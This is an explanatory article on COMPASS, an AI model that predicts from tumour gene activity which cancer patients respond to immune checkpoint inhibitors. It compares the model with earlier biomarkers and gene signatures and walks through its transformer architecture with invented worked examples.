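# COMPASS: an AI model that predicts which cancer patients respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors

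## Checkpoint inhibitors and the difficulty of choosing patients

COMPASS is an AI model that predicts whether a cancer patient's tumours will shrink on an immune checkpoint inhibitor (ICI), a type of drug that frees the immune system to attack the cancer. It bases the prediction on gene activity measured in a tumour sample. Marinka Zitnik, who works on biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, and her colleagues described the model in *Nature Medicine* on 3 July 2026. The drug company Roche helped develop it, as Kasianov reported in *Harvard and Roche Develop Foundation AI Model* (2025).

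Harvard Medical School announced that COMPASS outperformed the best existing approaches by 8.5 percent on data from patients treated in the past. The same announcement, which the cancer-education charity ecancer republished in full, later puts the gain at "nearly 10 percent on average" without explaining the difference. The test data covered 1,133 patients with seven kinds of cancer, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI model improves prediction of immunotherapy response across multiple cancers* (2026). The patients came from 16 cohorts, each a group from one trial or study, with their samples and outcomes. Their doctors had chosen the drugs without COMPASS, and Zitnik says trials must follow new patients forward before the model is used in the clinic.

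### How the drugs work

T cells are white blood cells central to the immune attack on tumours. *Advances in the application of multi-omics in tumor immunotherapy* explains that a T cell needs two signals to become active. First, its receptor must bind to an antigen, a fragment of protein that another cell displays on its surface. Second, the T-cell protein CD28 must bind to a molecule called B7 on that other cell.

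CTLA-4 interferes with the second signal. It appears on T cells once they are active and competes with CD28 for the same B7 molecules. When CTLA-4 outcompetes CD28, the T cell never fully activates and enters an inactive state called anergy. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors and Allograft Rejection Risk* describes this process in kidney transplants, where CTLA-4 also helps the body tolerate the new organ. The drug ipilimumab is an antibody that attaches to CTLA-4 and leaves B7 free for CD28.

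PD-1, which is also found on active T cells, weakens the first signal. Its partner, PD-L1, is found on other cells, often including tumour cells. When the two bind, PD-1 ends up next to the T-cell receptor, and an enzyme called SHP-2 removes phosphate groups from the receptor complex. Those phosphates transmit the signal that the receptor has found its antigen, so removing them weakens it. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Associated Cutaneous Adverse Events* describes this sequence. An antibody against either protein stops the two from binding. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab block PD-1, and atezolizumab blocks PD-L1.

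A feedback loop between T cells and PD-L1 matters for prediction. *Overcoming resistance to anti-PD-1/PD-L1 therapy in cancer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts work from 2002 which found that interferon gamma is the main driver of high PD-L1 in tumours. Attacking T cells release interferon gamma, so a tumour with a lot of PD-L1 may be one that T cells are already attacking, which is roughly when a PD-1 drug can help.

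These drugs remove a restraint on T cells, but they don't kill cancer cells directly or give T cells new targets. If no T cells have reached the tumour, or none of them recognise it, removing the restraint may achieve very little. The same restraint protects healthy tissue from excessive immune responses, as *Immune checkpoint inhibitors in melanoma* notes, so removing it can also cause T cells to attack the patient's own tissues, such as the skin.

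### Response rates and the cost of a wrong choice

The US Food and Drug Administration approved ipilimumab in 2011 and nivolumab in 2014. Li and colleagues now count 32 approved drugs against PD-1 or PD-L1 worldwide, for 26 types of cancer. Most patients who take one do not respond; according to Harvard, 10 to 40 percent do, depending on the cancer.

That range fits the common cases but is too narrow to cover the extremes. Li and colleagues pooled 118 trials of these drugs given alone, with 22,433 patients. Response rates ranged from 14.8 to 53 percent when the drugs were the first treatment, and from 2.3 to 48 percent after earlier treatments had failed. As a first treatment, they worked in around 15 percent of patients with gastric or liver cancer, compared with about half of those with Merkel cell carcinoma (a rare skin cancer) or colorectal cancer with a defect in DNA repair. Two drugs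 together can do better than one. In melanoma trials, 50 to 60 percent of patients responded to ipilimumab plus nivolumab, compared with 30 to 40 percent for a PD-1 drug alone (Gupta, Stukalin and colleagues, 2024, *Imaging response to immune checkpoint inhibitors in patients with advanced melanoma*).

The best estimate for the whole population comes from Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2025), in *How many people in the US are eligible for and respond to checkpoint inhibitors*. They calculated that 56.55 percent of all Americans with advanced cancer in 2023 were eligible for an ICI and 20.13 percent would respond to one. These figures imply that about 36 percent of eligible patients would respond, so nearly two in three would get the drug without a response.

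Those patients risk the side effects and lose time. For melanoma, we can roughly estimate how much. Noringriis, Donia and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term clinical outcome of patients with metastatic melanoma and initial stable disease*, followed 1,048 Danish patients on pembrolizumab. The first scan came at a median of 11 weeks, and by then the cancer had progressed in 369 of them. In Alberta, Gupta and colleagues found that patients whose best result on an ICI was progression lived a median of 6.4 months from the start of treatment. The two populations differ, but these figures suggest that such a patient is on the drug for about 40 percent of their remaining life before a scan shows that it has failed.

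Another drug might have worked in that time. *Pembrolizumab in PD-L1-positive advanced non-small cell lung carcinoma* pooled the results of lung cancer trials in which 404 of 931 patients responded to pembrolizumab and 209 of 876 responded to chemotherapy.

Wrongly steering a future responder away from an ICI is probably worse for the patient than treating someone who won't respond, because it could shorten their life by years. Former US president Jimmy Carter lived for nine years after a diagnosis of melanoma that had spread to his liver and brain, an outcome that Harvard largely credits to pembrolizumab. So a useful predictor must very rarely be wrong when it identifies a patient as unlikely to respond.

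### What counts as a response

"Response" here is defined by the size of tumours on a scan. Most trials use RECIST 1.1 (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours), which Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues (2009) set out in *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours*. Before treatment, a radiologist picks up to five tumours, at most two in any organ, measures the longest diameter of each (for lymph nodes, the short one) and adds the numbers. Radiologists repeat the measurements on later scans, and the sum puts the patient in one of four categories. The table below gives the thresholds from EORTC's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, and its last column gives the label in the COMPASS study.

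| Category | What happens to the measured tumours | COMPASS label |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | All of them disappear | Responder |
| Partial response | The sum falls by at least 30% from its starting value | Responder |
| Stable disease | Neither enough shrinkage nor enough growth for the other categories | Non-responder |
| Progressive disease | The sum rises by at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, from its lowest value so far, or a new tumour appears | Non-responder |

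A case from Zamboni, Cappello and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, shows how the cut-offs work. A 58-year-old woman with colorectal cancer was on chemotherapy. After three months the sum of her tumour diameters had fallen by 28 percent, which is stable disease. After six months it was down 45.6 percent, a partial response. At nine months it had grown by 63.4 percent from that low point, which is progression, although it was still about 11 percent below its starting value. Eisenhauer and colleagues wrote the rules to make trials comparable, not to guide the treatment of individual patients.

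Researchers disagree about how to classify stable disease. Before immunotherapy, it was usually a short pause before the cancer grew again, so oncologists counted only shrinkage as success, according to *Imaging Assessment of Tumor Response in the Era of Immunotherapy*. Then some melanoma patients on ipilimumab stayed stable for a long time, which counted as an effect of the drug under criteria from 2009.

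Patients with stable disease survived longer than those whose disease progressed, but not as long as responders. In Alberta, their median survival was 33.7 months, compared with 6.4 months for patients who progressed, while more than half of the responders were still alive when the study ended. The 33.7-month figure is imprecise because only 23 of the 198 patients had stable disease. Putting stable and progressive disease under one label therefore groups patients with very different prospects.

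In the Danish data, the case for counting stable disease as a benefit depends on when patients are classified. Of 233 patients who were stable at the first scan, 96 later had a partial or complete response, and 49 were alive without progression when the study closed, after at least two years. Of those 49, 45 were among the 96 whose tumours eventually shrank, so only four patients whose best result was stable disease had such lasting control. A study that uses each patient's best result over the whole treatment will therefore count most patients with lasting control as responders, even if it treats stable disease as non-response. Using the first scan instead would mislabel many of them. Harvard's announcement does not specify which method the 16 cohorts used.

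The share of patients counted as responders depends heavily on the definition of "responder". Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Assessment of Transcriptomic Biomarkers for Immune Checkpoint Blockade Response*, list four common definitions. In their pooled data from ten studies, 28.4 percent of patients had a complete or partial response. When they also counted stable disease, 316 of 625 patients were responders, just over half. An expert panel in *Clinical definition of secondary resistance to immunotherapy in non‐small cell lung cancer* counts stable disease as a benefit if it lasts six months. Other studies, such as *CT radiomics machine learning for predicting treatment response*, count all of it. Scores from studies that count all stable disease are not comparable with scores for COMPASS, because the models predict different outcomes.

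Counting only shrinkage as a response is common and defensible, but it means that a COMPASS "non-responder" can be someone whose cancer the drug kept from growing for years. Immune cells entering a tumour can also introduce a small error by making it swell before it shrinks. Zamboni and colleagues estimate that this "pseudoprogression" happens in around 3 to 5 percent of patients.

### Reading gene activity in a tumour

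COMPASS takes bulk RNA sequencing data as its input. A cell that is using a gene copies it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene measures that gene's activity. The laboratory extracts RNA from a piece of tumour, and a machine reads millions of short fragments of it. Software then turns these reads into a number for each gene. Sun and colleagues, for instance, discarded the poor-quality reads, matched the rest against a reference list of human RNA sequences and totalled them by gene.

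The usual unit for the result is transcripts per million. Long genes produce more fragments than short ones, so the software divides each gene's count by its length, then rescales the values in each sample to add up to a million. COMPASS takes a profile in this unit and the cancer type as input, according to Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS Immunotherapy Treatment Prediction Tool*. The model uses nearly 16,000 genes.

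"Bulk" means that the RNA comes from everything in the sample, including cancer cells, T cells, blood vessels and scar-like tissue, so the result is an average. If a gene that only T cells use measures twice as high in one tumour as in another, the first tumour could have twice as many T cells, or the same number each using the gene twice as much. The measurement can't distinguish between these cases or show where in the tumour the T cells were.

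Even so, an average is enough to separate two broad kinds of tumour. Immune cells have moved into an immune-inflamed tumour, so it contains plenty of RNA from immune-cell genes. An immune desert has few such cells. According to Harvard, inflamed tumours generally respond to the drugs and deserts generally do not, as one would expect from how the drugs work. But some inflamed tumours keep growing through treatment and some deserts shrink, often enough to make the distinction unreliable as a test. The other markers that doctors and researchers had before COMPASS were also unreliable.

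### Accuracy and AUC

Researchers commonly use two scores to compare predictors, and the two can rank the same predictors differently. In an invented example, a model gives each of ten patients a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning a response is more likely. Three of the patients later respond.

| Patient | Model's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | Response |
| B | 0.84 | No response |
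| C | 0.77 | Response |
| D | 0.65 | No response |
| E | 0.58 | No response |
| F | 0.49 | Response |
| G | 0.40 | No response |
| H | 0.33 | No response |
| I | 0.21 | No response |
| J | 0.12 | No response |

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly, and it depends on a cut-off. If everyone scoring above 0.5 counts as a predicted responder, the model is right about A, C, G, H, I and J and wrong about the other four, so its accuracy is 60 percent. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 increases accuracy to 80 percent, even though the scores are the same. Accuracy also means little on its own when most patients do not respond. A model that predicted failure for all ten patients would be 70 percent accurate but would identify nobody who would benefit.

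AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen responder has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-responder. Three responders and seven non-responders form 21 possible pairs. A outscores all seven non-responders, C outscores six, and F outscores four, so the responder scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs and the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In a group this small, one patient can shift the result noticeably. If B and C swapped scores, the AUC would rise to 18 out of 21, or 0.86.

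Harvard announced an 8.5 percent "boost in accuracy" from COMPASS but did not give a starting figure or specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the next-best method scored 0.70, COMPASS would score 0.76 with a relative gain and 0.785 with a gain in percentage points. If the figure literally means accuracy, in percentage points, COMPASS would make eight or nine more correct predictions per hundred patients.

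## The tests and gene signatures that came before

Doctors have three laboratory tests that help them decide who should get an ICI. They can stain the tumour for PD-L1, count its mutations or look for a fault in its DNA repair. All three pick out patients who are more likely to respond, but relying on any one of them would deny the drug to many others who would respond.

### PD-L1 staining

A pathologist stains a thin slice of the tumour with an antibody that binds to PD-L1. The result is usually the tumour proportion score, the percentage of cancer cells with stain on their surface. For some cancers, the pathologist also counts stained immune cells, which gives a score on a different scale.

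If a tumour has very little PD-L1, the drugs have less to block. PD-L1 is also often a sign of active T cells. A team from Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, pointed this out in an abstract for the *31st Annual Meeting and Associated Programs of the Society for Immunotherapy of Cancer* (2016).

The test matters most in lung cancer. Since 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed pembrolizumab alone as the first treatment for advanced non-small cell lung cancer (the most common kind of lung cancer) if at least 1 percent of the cancer cells stain. The tumour must also have no changes in the genes EGFR and ALK, which are treated with other drugs. Patients below 1 percent can still get pembrolizumab, but with chemotherapy.

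Ravi, Hellmann and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic and transcriptomic analysis of checkpoint blockade response*, gathered data on 393 patients who took a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug, most of them without any other cancer drug. Of the 224 with a PD-L1 result, 42 percent had PD-L1 staining on at least half of their cancer cells, and 25 percent had it on fewer than 1 percent of those cells. Patients with staining on a larger share of their cancer cells responded more often.

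Many patients with PD-L1-positive tumours do not respond to checkpoint inhibitors. In the pooled lung cancer trials, everyone on pembrolizumab had a PD-L1-positive tumour, and more than half did not respond. A low PD-L1 score isn't a safe reason to withhold treatment either. In the melanoma trial CheckMate 067, 57.5 percent of patients with PD-L1 staining on at least 5 percent of their cancer cells responded to nivolumab alone, as did 41.3 percent of patients below that cut-off.

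*PD-L1 Tumor Expression as a Predictive Biomarker of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors' Response* nevertheless recommends routine testing to select melanoma patients for treatment, because the drugs are expensive. Among its 210 Brazilian patients, those with more than 1 percent staining responded more often, although the study also counted stable disease lasting over six months as a response. This supports using PD-L1 to help predict response, but it doesn't show that doctors could safely withhold the drugs from patients who test negative.

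Some of these errors probably occur because the pathologist examines only one piece of the tumour, taken on one day. The amount of PD-L1 can differ between parts of the same tumour and can change as the immune attack changes.

### Tumour mutational burden

Tumour mutational burden is the number of mutations per million bases (letters) of the tumour's DNA. To measure it, a laboratory reads the DNA and separates the tumour's own mutations from variants the patient was born with, ideally by also reading DNA from healthy tissue or blood. Ravi and colleagues counted only the mutations that change a protein.

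Those mutations should help T cells, because a changed protein can produce neoantigens, fragments that T cells can recognise as foreign because healthy cells don't have them. More mutations mean more chances that at least one fragment provokes an attack. In the lung cancer data, the median burden was 14.0 mutations per million bases in responders, 9.0 in patients with stable disease and 7.4 in those whose cancer progressed.

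A mutation count doesn't show which of a tumour's cells carry the mutations, and two tumours with the same count can differ in how many neoantigens their cells share. Ravi and colleagues separated neoantigens found throughout a tumour from those found in only some of its cells. Only the number of shared neoantigens was clearly linked to response. This makes sense, since T cells that recognise only some of a tumour's cells would leave the rest growing.

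In 2020 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for any solid tumour with at least 10 mutations per million bases, if the tumour had grown despite earlier treatment and the patient had no satisfactory alternative. The approval was based on the trial KEYNOTE-158, in which 30 of the 102 patients who met this cut-off responded (29 percent), compared with 43 of the 688 who did not meet it (about 6 percent). A doctor who treated only patients who met the cut-off would therefore have missed 43 of the 73 responders.

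The risk of withholding treatment also depends on the cancer. *Developing a Clinically Translational AI Model to Predict Immunotherapy Response*, by the developers of LORIS, a model that combines several clinical measurements, notes that patients with a low burden can still have a 20 percent chance of responding.

### Mismatch-repair deficiency

Cells make small copying errors whenever they duplicate their DNA, and mismatch-repair proteins correct them. Some tumours have lost one of these proteins. A pathologist can check for the loss directly by staining the tumour for four of the proteins. A laboratory can also check for its effect on microsatellites, stretches of DNA where the same few letters repeat many times. Copying errors are common there, and without repair the stretches change length, which doctors call microsatellite instability.

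A tumour with mismatch-repair deficiency collects mutations quickly, including many small insertions and deletions. These can shift how the cell reads the rest of the gene, so the part of the protein made after the error is unfamiliar to the immune system. Ravi and colleagues found that lung cancers with more insertions and deletions responded more often, which fits this explanation, although mismatch-repair deficiency is rare in lung cancer.

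In 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for solid tumours with defective DNA mismatch repair, once other treatment had failed. It was the agency's first cancer approval based on a marker rather than on where the cancer started. In the five trials supporting the approval, 39.6 percent of 149 patients responded. In 2020 the FDA also approved pembrolizumab as a first treatment for advanced colorectal cancer with the same defect.

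The defect is a good reason to treat a patient, but its absence does little to predict whether a patient will respond. Melanomas rarely have it, yet many melanoma patients respond to a PD-1 drug.

### The T-cell-inflamed profile

Measuring RNA lets researchers look at many parts of the immune response together, usually with a gene signature, a score computed from the activity of a fixed set of genes. COMPASS's developers compared their model with such signatures, including four that turn the same measurements into predictions in quite different ways.

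Ayers, Lunceford and colleagues at Merck developed the T-cell-inflamed profile in *IFN-γ–related mRNA profile predicts clinical response to PD-1 blockade*. They began with 19 melanoma patients on pembrolizumab and looked for immune genes that were more active in those who benefited. They refined the list in 220 patients with nine types of cancer, then tested it in 96 others with head and neck cancer. Some of the final profile's 18 genes respond to interferon gamma and help cells display antigens, while others attract T cells or help them kill. A few, including the gene for PD-L1, restrain T cells once an attack has begun.

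To get the score, the laboratory adjusts each gene's activity using "housekeeping" genes, which are about equally active in most cells, and takes the logarithm. It then multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈

Here x is a gene's adjusted activity and w its weight. Suppose there were only three genes, with weights of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. A tumour with activities of 2, 3 and 1 would score 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.85, and a tumour with 1, 1 and 1 would score 0.40. The weights don't change from patient to patient, so a hospital could score a single tumour without measuring any others.

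The profile compared well with PD-L1 staining, according to *The Combination of Radiotherapy With Immunotherapy and Potential Predictive Biomarkers for Treatment of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients*. It also varied more among patients with the same cancer than between cancer types. That is encouraging, because a score that only distinguished cancer types would give doctors no new information.

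The profile also seems to carry different information from mutational burden. *Advancing immunotherapy for esophageal cancer* describes how Cristescu and colleagues split patients from four pembrolizumab trials into four groups, by whether burden and profile were each high or low. The patients with both high responded best. One would expect this if a drug needs both T cells in the tumour and something for them to recognise.

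Ayers and colleagues concluded that the features in their profile were "necessary, but not always sufficient" for patients to benefit. "Necessary" looks too strong, given Harvard's observation that some immune-desert tumours also shrink on these drugs. It is easier to accept that the features are not always sufficient, which raises the question of why an inflamed tumour would resist treatment.

### TIDE

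TIDE (Tumor Immune Dysfunction and Exclusion) tries to answer that question. In *Signatures of T cell dysfunction and exclusion predict cancer immunotherapy response*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2018) started from two ways a tumour can escape the immune system. T cells may reach the tumour but work badly (dysfunction), or something may keep them out (exclusion).

Few patients on ICIs had RNA data at the time, so the researchers learned both patterns mostly from patients who had not taken these drugs. They first estimated how many killer T cells each tumour contained by averaging the activity of five genes that these cells use. Then they looked for genes that changed the link between T cells and survival. In metastatic melanoma, for example, patients with more killer T cells lived longer, but only if TGFB1, a gene for a protein that suppresses immune cells, was not very active.

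They tested each gene with a survival model that, leaving out the baseline risk, has this form:

log(risk of death) = a × T + b × G + d × T × G

T is the level of killer T cells, G is the activity of the gene, and d measures how much G changes the effect of T on risk. Suppose a is −0.6 and d is 0.4. Each extra unit of T then lowers the logarithm of the risk by 0.6 when G is 0, but by only 0.2 when G is 1, so higher activity of this gene is associated with weaker protection from T cells. TIDE divides d by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a dysfunction score for the gene. Jiang and colleagues averaged these scores over five cancers in which enough genes showed a clear effect.

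The exclusion pattern is the average gene activity of three kinds of cell that keep T cells out of tumours, including fibroblasts, which make scar-like tissue.

A new tumour then goes through two steps:

1. If all five T-cell genes are more active than their average in the data set, TIDE treats the tumour as rich in T cells. Otherwise it treats it as poor in them.
2. TIDE calculates how closely the tumour's whole gene profile correlates with the dysfunction pattern, if the tumour is rich in T cells, or with the exclusion pattern, if it is poor in them. A high correlation predicts that the drug will fail.

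Jiang and colleagues cite mouse experiments in which PD-1 drugs revived T cells at an early stage of dysfunction but not at a late one. Their own dysfunction pattern looked more like the late stage, which may explain why it predicts failure even though the drugs are supposed to revive dysfunctional T cells.

In melanoma, TIDE predicted outcomes on PD-1 and CTLA-4 drugs better than PD-L1 or mutational burden did. Of the five cancers, only melanoma had public data for this test, so it is uncertain how well TIDE works in other cancers.

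Because the first step compares a tumour with the average of its data set, TIDE's prediction can also depend on which other tumours are in that set. The same tumour could count as rich in T cells among immune deserts and poor in them among inflamed tumours. TIDE would compare it with a different pattern in each case, and could reverse its prediction.

A score learned from the survival of patients who didn't take ICIs may also be partly prognostic, meaning that it identifies patients who will do better whatever the treatment. A predictive score identifies those who gain from a particular drug. A study in which every patient takes an ICI can't separate the two effects.

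### IMPRES

Auslander and colleagues made a much simpler score for melanoma, the immuno-predictive score (IMPRES). *Molecular Susceptibility and Treatment Challenges in Melanoma* explains that it uses 28 genes that either stimulate or restrain T cells, and depends only on which gene in a pair is more active. Each of the 15 comparisons adds one point if the result favours response, so the score runs from 0 to 15.

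The invented example below uses five comparisons. A patient gets a point whenever the gene named first has the higher value.

| Comparison | Patient 1 | Point | Patient 2 | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher than B | 12 and 5 | 1 | 3 and 8 | 0 |
| C higher than D | 40 and 39 | 1 | 41 and 6 | 1 |
| E higher than F | 7 and 21 | 0 | 2 and 9 | 0 |
| G higher than H | 18 and 2 | 1 | 5 and 6 | 0 |
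| J higher than K | 30 and 11 | 1 | 15 and 14 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **2** |

If another laboratory's method doubled every value, neither total would change. This is the main advantage of comparing genes within one tumour, because laboratories often measure on different scales. Errors that affect one gene more than another can still change the score. If a laboratory measured gene D 10 percent too high, Patient 1's value for D would rise from 39 to 42.9, above the 40 for C, and the total would fall to 3. The score also ignores the size of each difference. In Patient 1, C is barely higher than D and G is nine times as high as H, but each comparison adds one point.

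Auslander and colleagues chose the pairs using neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer that sometimes disappears without treatment. They reasoned that the immune activity behind those recoveries might also help melanoma patients on an ICI. In melanoma, IMPRES identified all the responders but missed half the non-responders, according to *Molecular Susceptibility and Treatment Challenges in Melanoma*.

A test with this pattern of errors would be very useful. If 40 of 100 melanoma patients would respond to treatment, IMPRES would predict a response in all 40 and in 30 of the other 60. The remaining 30 could try another treatment, and no one who would have responded would miss out. This benefit depends entirely on the result holding up in new patients.

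### NetBio and the later POSTECH models

NetBio starts from the drug's target, such as PD-1 or PD-L1. Public databases record interactions between proteins as a network. In *Network-based machine learning approach to predict immunotherapy response in cancer patients*, Kong, Ha and colleagues used such a network to find genes whose proteins are close to the target. These genes seem more likely than others to influence the drug's effect.

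The researchers measured closeness by network propagation. For example, a target with two neighbours, A and B, starts with a value of 1 and passes 0.5 to each. If A's only other neighbour is C, A then passes 0.25 back to the target and 0.25 to C. The full calculation repeats this many times and keeps returning some of the value to the target, so proteins with many short routes to it end up with high values.

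NetBio then finds the pathways, groups of genes that do a job together, in which high-scoring genes are unusually common. It measures how active each of these pathways is in a patient's tumour and combines the results by logistic regression:

chance of response = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the activity of a pathway. The starting value b and the weights w come from data on patients whose response is known. With a starting value of −1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5, a tumour with pathway activities of 2 and 1 has s = 0.1 and a 52 percent chance of response. If the activity of the first pathway falls to 0.5, s is −1.1 and the chance drops to 25 percent.

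Kong and colleagues collected data from more than 700 patients on ICIs who had melanoma, gastric cancer or bladder cancer, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Korea designs AI-based precision medicine technology for immunotherapy response* (2022). That is a lot of patients for this field but few for a model that could choose from thousands of genes, because many of those genes will match the outcomes by chance. NetBio uses the network to shorten the list of genes before it is trained on the patients' responses. But this means it can't use a gene far from the target in the network, even one that makes the tumour resistant.

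Several members of Kong's team at Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) in South Korea later built a second model, which used networks of signals between cells (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Cell-cell communication network-based interpretable machine learning*).

In October 2026, the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) reported on another POSTECH method in a short item, *AI能提前预测癌症对免疫疗法反应* (2026). It describes an AI method that analyses patients' genetic information to predict their response before treatment. According to the item, the work appeared in a journal called *Digital Medicine*. The item gives no accuracy figure and doesn't name the cancers or explain how the method works, so it can't be used to rank the method above or below COMPASS.

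### Failures to reproduce the signatures

Carter and colleagues re-examined IMPRES and concluded that there was not enough evidence to call it a reliable predictor in melanoma, according to *Functional Gene Expression Signatures from On-Treatment Tumor Specimens Predict Anti-PD1 Blockade Response*. Auslander and two co-authors defended the score in a published reply in 2019.

Doubts like these arise because 28 genes form 378 possible pairs. Even if none of the pairs had anything to do with response, about 19 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, more than the 15 that IMPRES uses. Choosing the pairs in neuroblastoma and testing them in melanoma guards against this, but only if the choice of pairs and the details of the test were settled before anyone looked at the melanoma results.

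Another melanoma signature, ImmuneCells.Sig, had a similar history. In *A gene expression signature of TREM2hi macrophages and γδ T cells predicts immunotherapy response*, its developers compared it with 12 earlier signatures in four data sets, and it came first in all four. IMPRES came second in two of them, third in one and fifth in the other. According to *Functional Gene Expression Signatures from On-Treatment Tumor Specimens*, Xiao and colleagues later found that ImmuneCells.Sig did not predict robustly across four melanoma data sets. That paper may be biased against older signatures, because it promotes rival ones measured after treatment has begun. Still, ranking first in a comparison run by a signature's own developers is weak evidence, and Harvard's figure for COMPASS also comes from a comparison run by its developers.

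Ravi and colleagues checked two of their lung cancer results in a separate group of patients. Changes in the gene ATM had been linked to better response in the first group, and in the second they were linked to longer survival. Extra copies of the gene TERT had been linked to poorer response, but this link did not reappear. The researchers suggest that the DNA test used in the second group may have been worse at detecting extra copies. The original link could also have been due to chance, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

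The same lung cancer study shows how hard it is to choose genes. It had usable RNA data from 152 tumours, but only three genes differed reliably between responders and non-responders after correction for the number of genes tested. All three help cells cut proteins into the fragments that T cells recognise. Many other immune genes, including those for PD-L1 and several T-cell proteins, differed in the expected direction but did not meet the corrected threshold. Because so many of the signals are weak and related, two teams can reasonably choose different genes, and a small change in the patients studied can change the list.

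Differences between laboratories add to the problem. Samples that one laboratory handles together often share small distortions, called batch effects, and a signature can reflect these distortions rather than biology. *Functional Gene Expression Signatures from On-Treatment Tumor Specimens* names batch effects as one reason signatures measured before treatment have predicted poorly.

Companies have still used signatures in research. Merck turned its profile into a test for pembrolizumab trials. Genentech developed an eight-gene signature that was associated with benefit from atezolizumab, according to the Society for Immunotherapy of Cancer's *SITC cancer immunotherapy resource document*. But lung cancer doctors don't routinely use such scores, partly because there is no standard way to measure them and no validated cut-off, according to *Current and future immunotherapies for NSCLC*. A cut-off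 chosen with one measuring method may classify patients differently with another.

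## How COMPASS turns tumour RNA into a prediction

The T-cell-inflamed profile multiplies the activity of 18 genes by fixed weights. COMPASS starts with 15,672 genes, and how much each gene counts can depend on the activity of the others in the same tumour. The model then condenses the gene activity into a few dozen named biological scores and predicts response from those.

The stages below show how COMPASS would process RNA data from an invented melanoma patient's tumour, sampled before treatment. The sizes come from Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, a research summary for doctors.

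| Stage | What it contains or produces |
|---|---|
| Input | 15,672 gene values and a code for the cancer type |
| Encoder | A list of numbers for each gene, adjusted for the other genes |
| Gene signatures | 132 scores, each for a chosen group of genes |
| Concepts | 43 scores for cell types and biological processes |
| Classifier | The probabilities of response and non-response |

### The input

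The patient's data form one row of a table. The first column holds the cancer code, and each other column holds one gene's activity in transcripts per million, according to PyPI's *COMPASS*, the software's page on the Python package index. Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS immune-response remote tool* specifies that the code is a whole number from 0 to 32, which matches the 33 cancer types in the pretraining data. Merkel cell carcinoma, one of the cancers that respond best to ICIs, isn't among those types, so it has no code of its own.

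COMPASS's input covers more than three-quarters of the about 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, including many with no particular link to immunity. Harvard's announcement, in ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs*, describes the genes as having known roles in immune cell states, signalling and the tumour's surroundings, but that description fits the signatures better than the input.

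The Zitnik Lab's August 2026 instructions require the table to include all 15,672 genes, so a hospital that measures only a small panel of immune genes can't use the current tool. An older page from the lab recommended a minimum of about 100 genes.

Gene activity varies enormously, so a few very active genes could outweigh the rest. The usual remedy, described in *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* (Liang, Chhuo and colleagues, 2026), is to replace each value x with the natural logarithm of x + 1. A value of 0 stays at 0, 9 becomes 2.3 and 999 becomes 6.9.

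Unlike TIDE, COMPASS can score one patient without data on any others.

### How the encoder relates genes to each other

The encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Chatbots use it to relate the words in a text to each other, and COMPASS uses it to relate genes. The encoder represents each gene as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector using the vectors of other genes, in a step called attention.

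For each gene, attention takes a weighted average of what the genes contribute:

new value = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Here vⱼ is the contribution of gene j, and sⱼ is its relevance to the gene that the encoder is updating. The division makes the weights a add up to 1. The network calculates both s and v from the current vectors, using parameters learned in training.

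This invented example uses three genes, and single numbers instead of vectors. CD8A is a gene typical of killer T cells, GZMB codes for a protein these cells use to kill, and TGFB1 codes for a protein that suppresses immune cells. Suppose the genes' relevance to CD8A is 2, 1 and 0, and their contributions are 4, 2 and −1. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the new value for CD8A is about 3.1.

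In a second tumour, CD8A and GZMB are just as active, but TGFB1 is much more active. Suppose this raises TGFB1's relevance to 2 and changes its contribution to −3. The new value for CD8A then falls to about 0.7, even though the measured CD8A activity is the same in both tumours.

A fixed signature can lower the score for high TGFB1, but it does so by the same amount whether or not there are T cells to suppress. TIDE can represent this kind of interaction, but its developers tested one gene at a time. A transformer can represent interactions among many genes at once, but that flexibility also lets it fit many coincidences, especially when trained on few patients.

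Attention also takes a lot of computation. If the encoder compares every gene with every other, 15,672 genes produce about 246 million comparisons per tumour. For people who want to repeat the pretraining, version 2.0.4 of *COMPASS* on PyPI provides a subset of 2,475 immune-related genes to save time and memory. That would cut the comparisons to about 6 million.

### From genes to concepts

The next stage combines the encoded genes into 132 signatures. People chose the genes in each signature using existing knowledge of immune cell types and states, signalling pathways and non-immune tumour biology. COMPASS then combines the signatures into 43 broader concepts. *BIOCOMPASS* (Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns, 2026) gives genome integrity, cell proliferation and immune checkpoints as examples.

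Consultant360 gives the number of signatures and concepts but not the rule for combining genes. Simple averages can illustrate the idea. Suppose a killer T-cell signature has three genes, with encoded values of 3.1 for CD8A and 2.0 and 0.9 for the others, so it scores 2.0. If another T-cell signature scores 1.0, the killer T-cell concept scores 1.5. In the second tumour, CD8A had an encoded value of 0.7. If nothing else changed, the first signature would score 1.2 and the concept 1.1.

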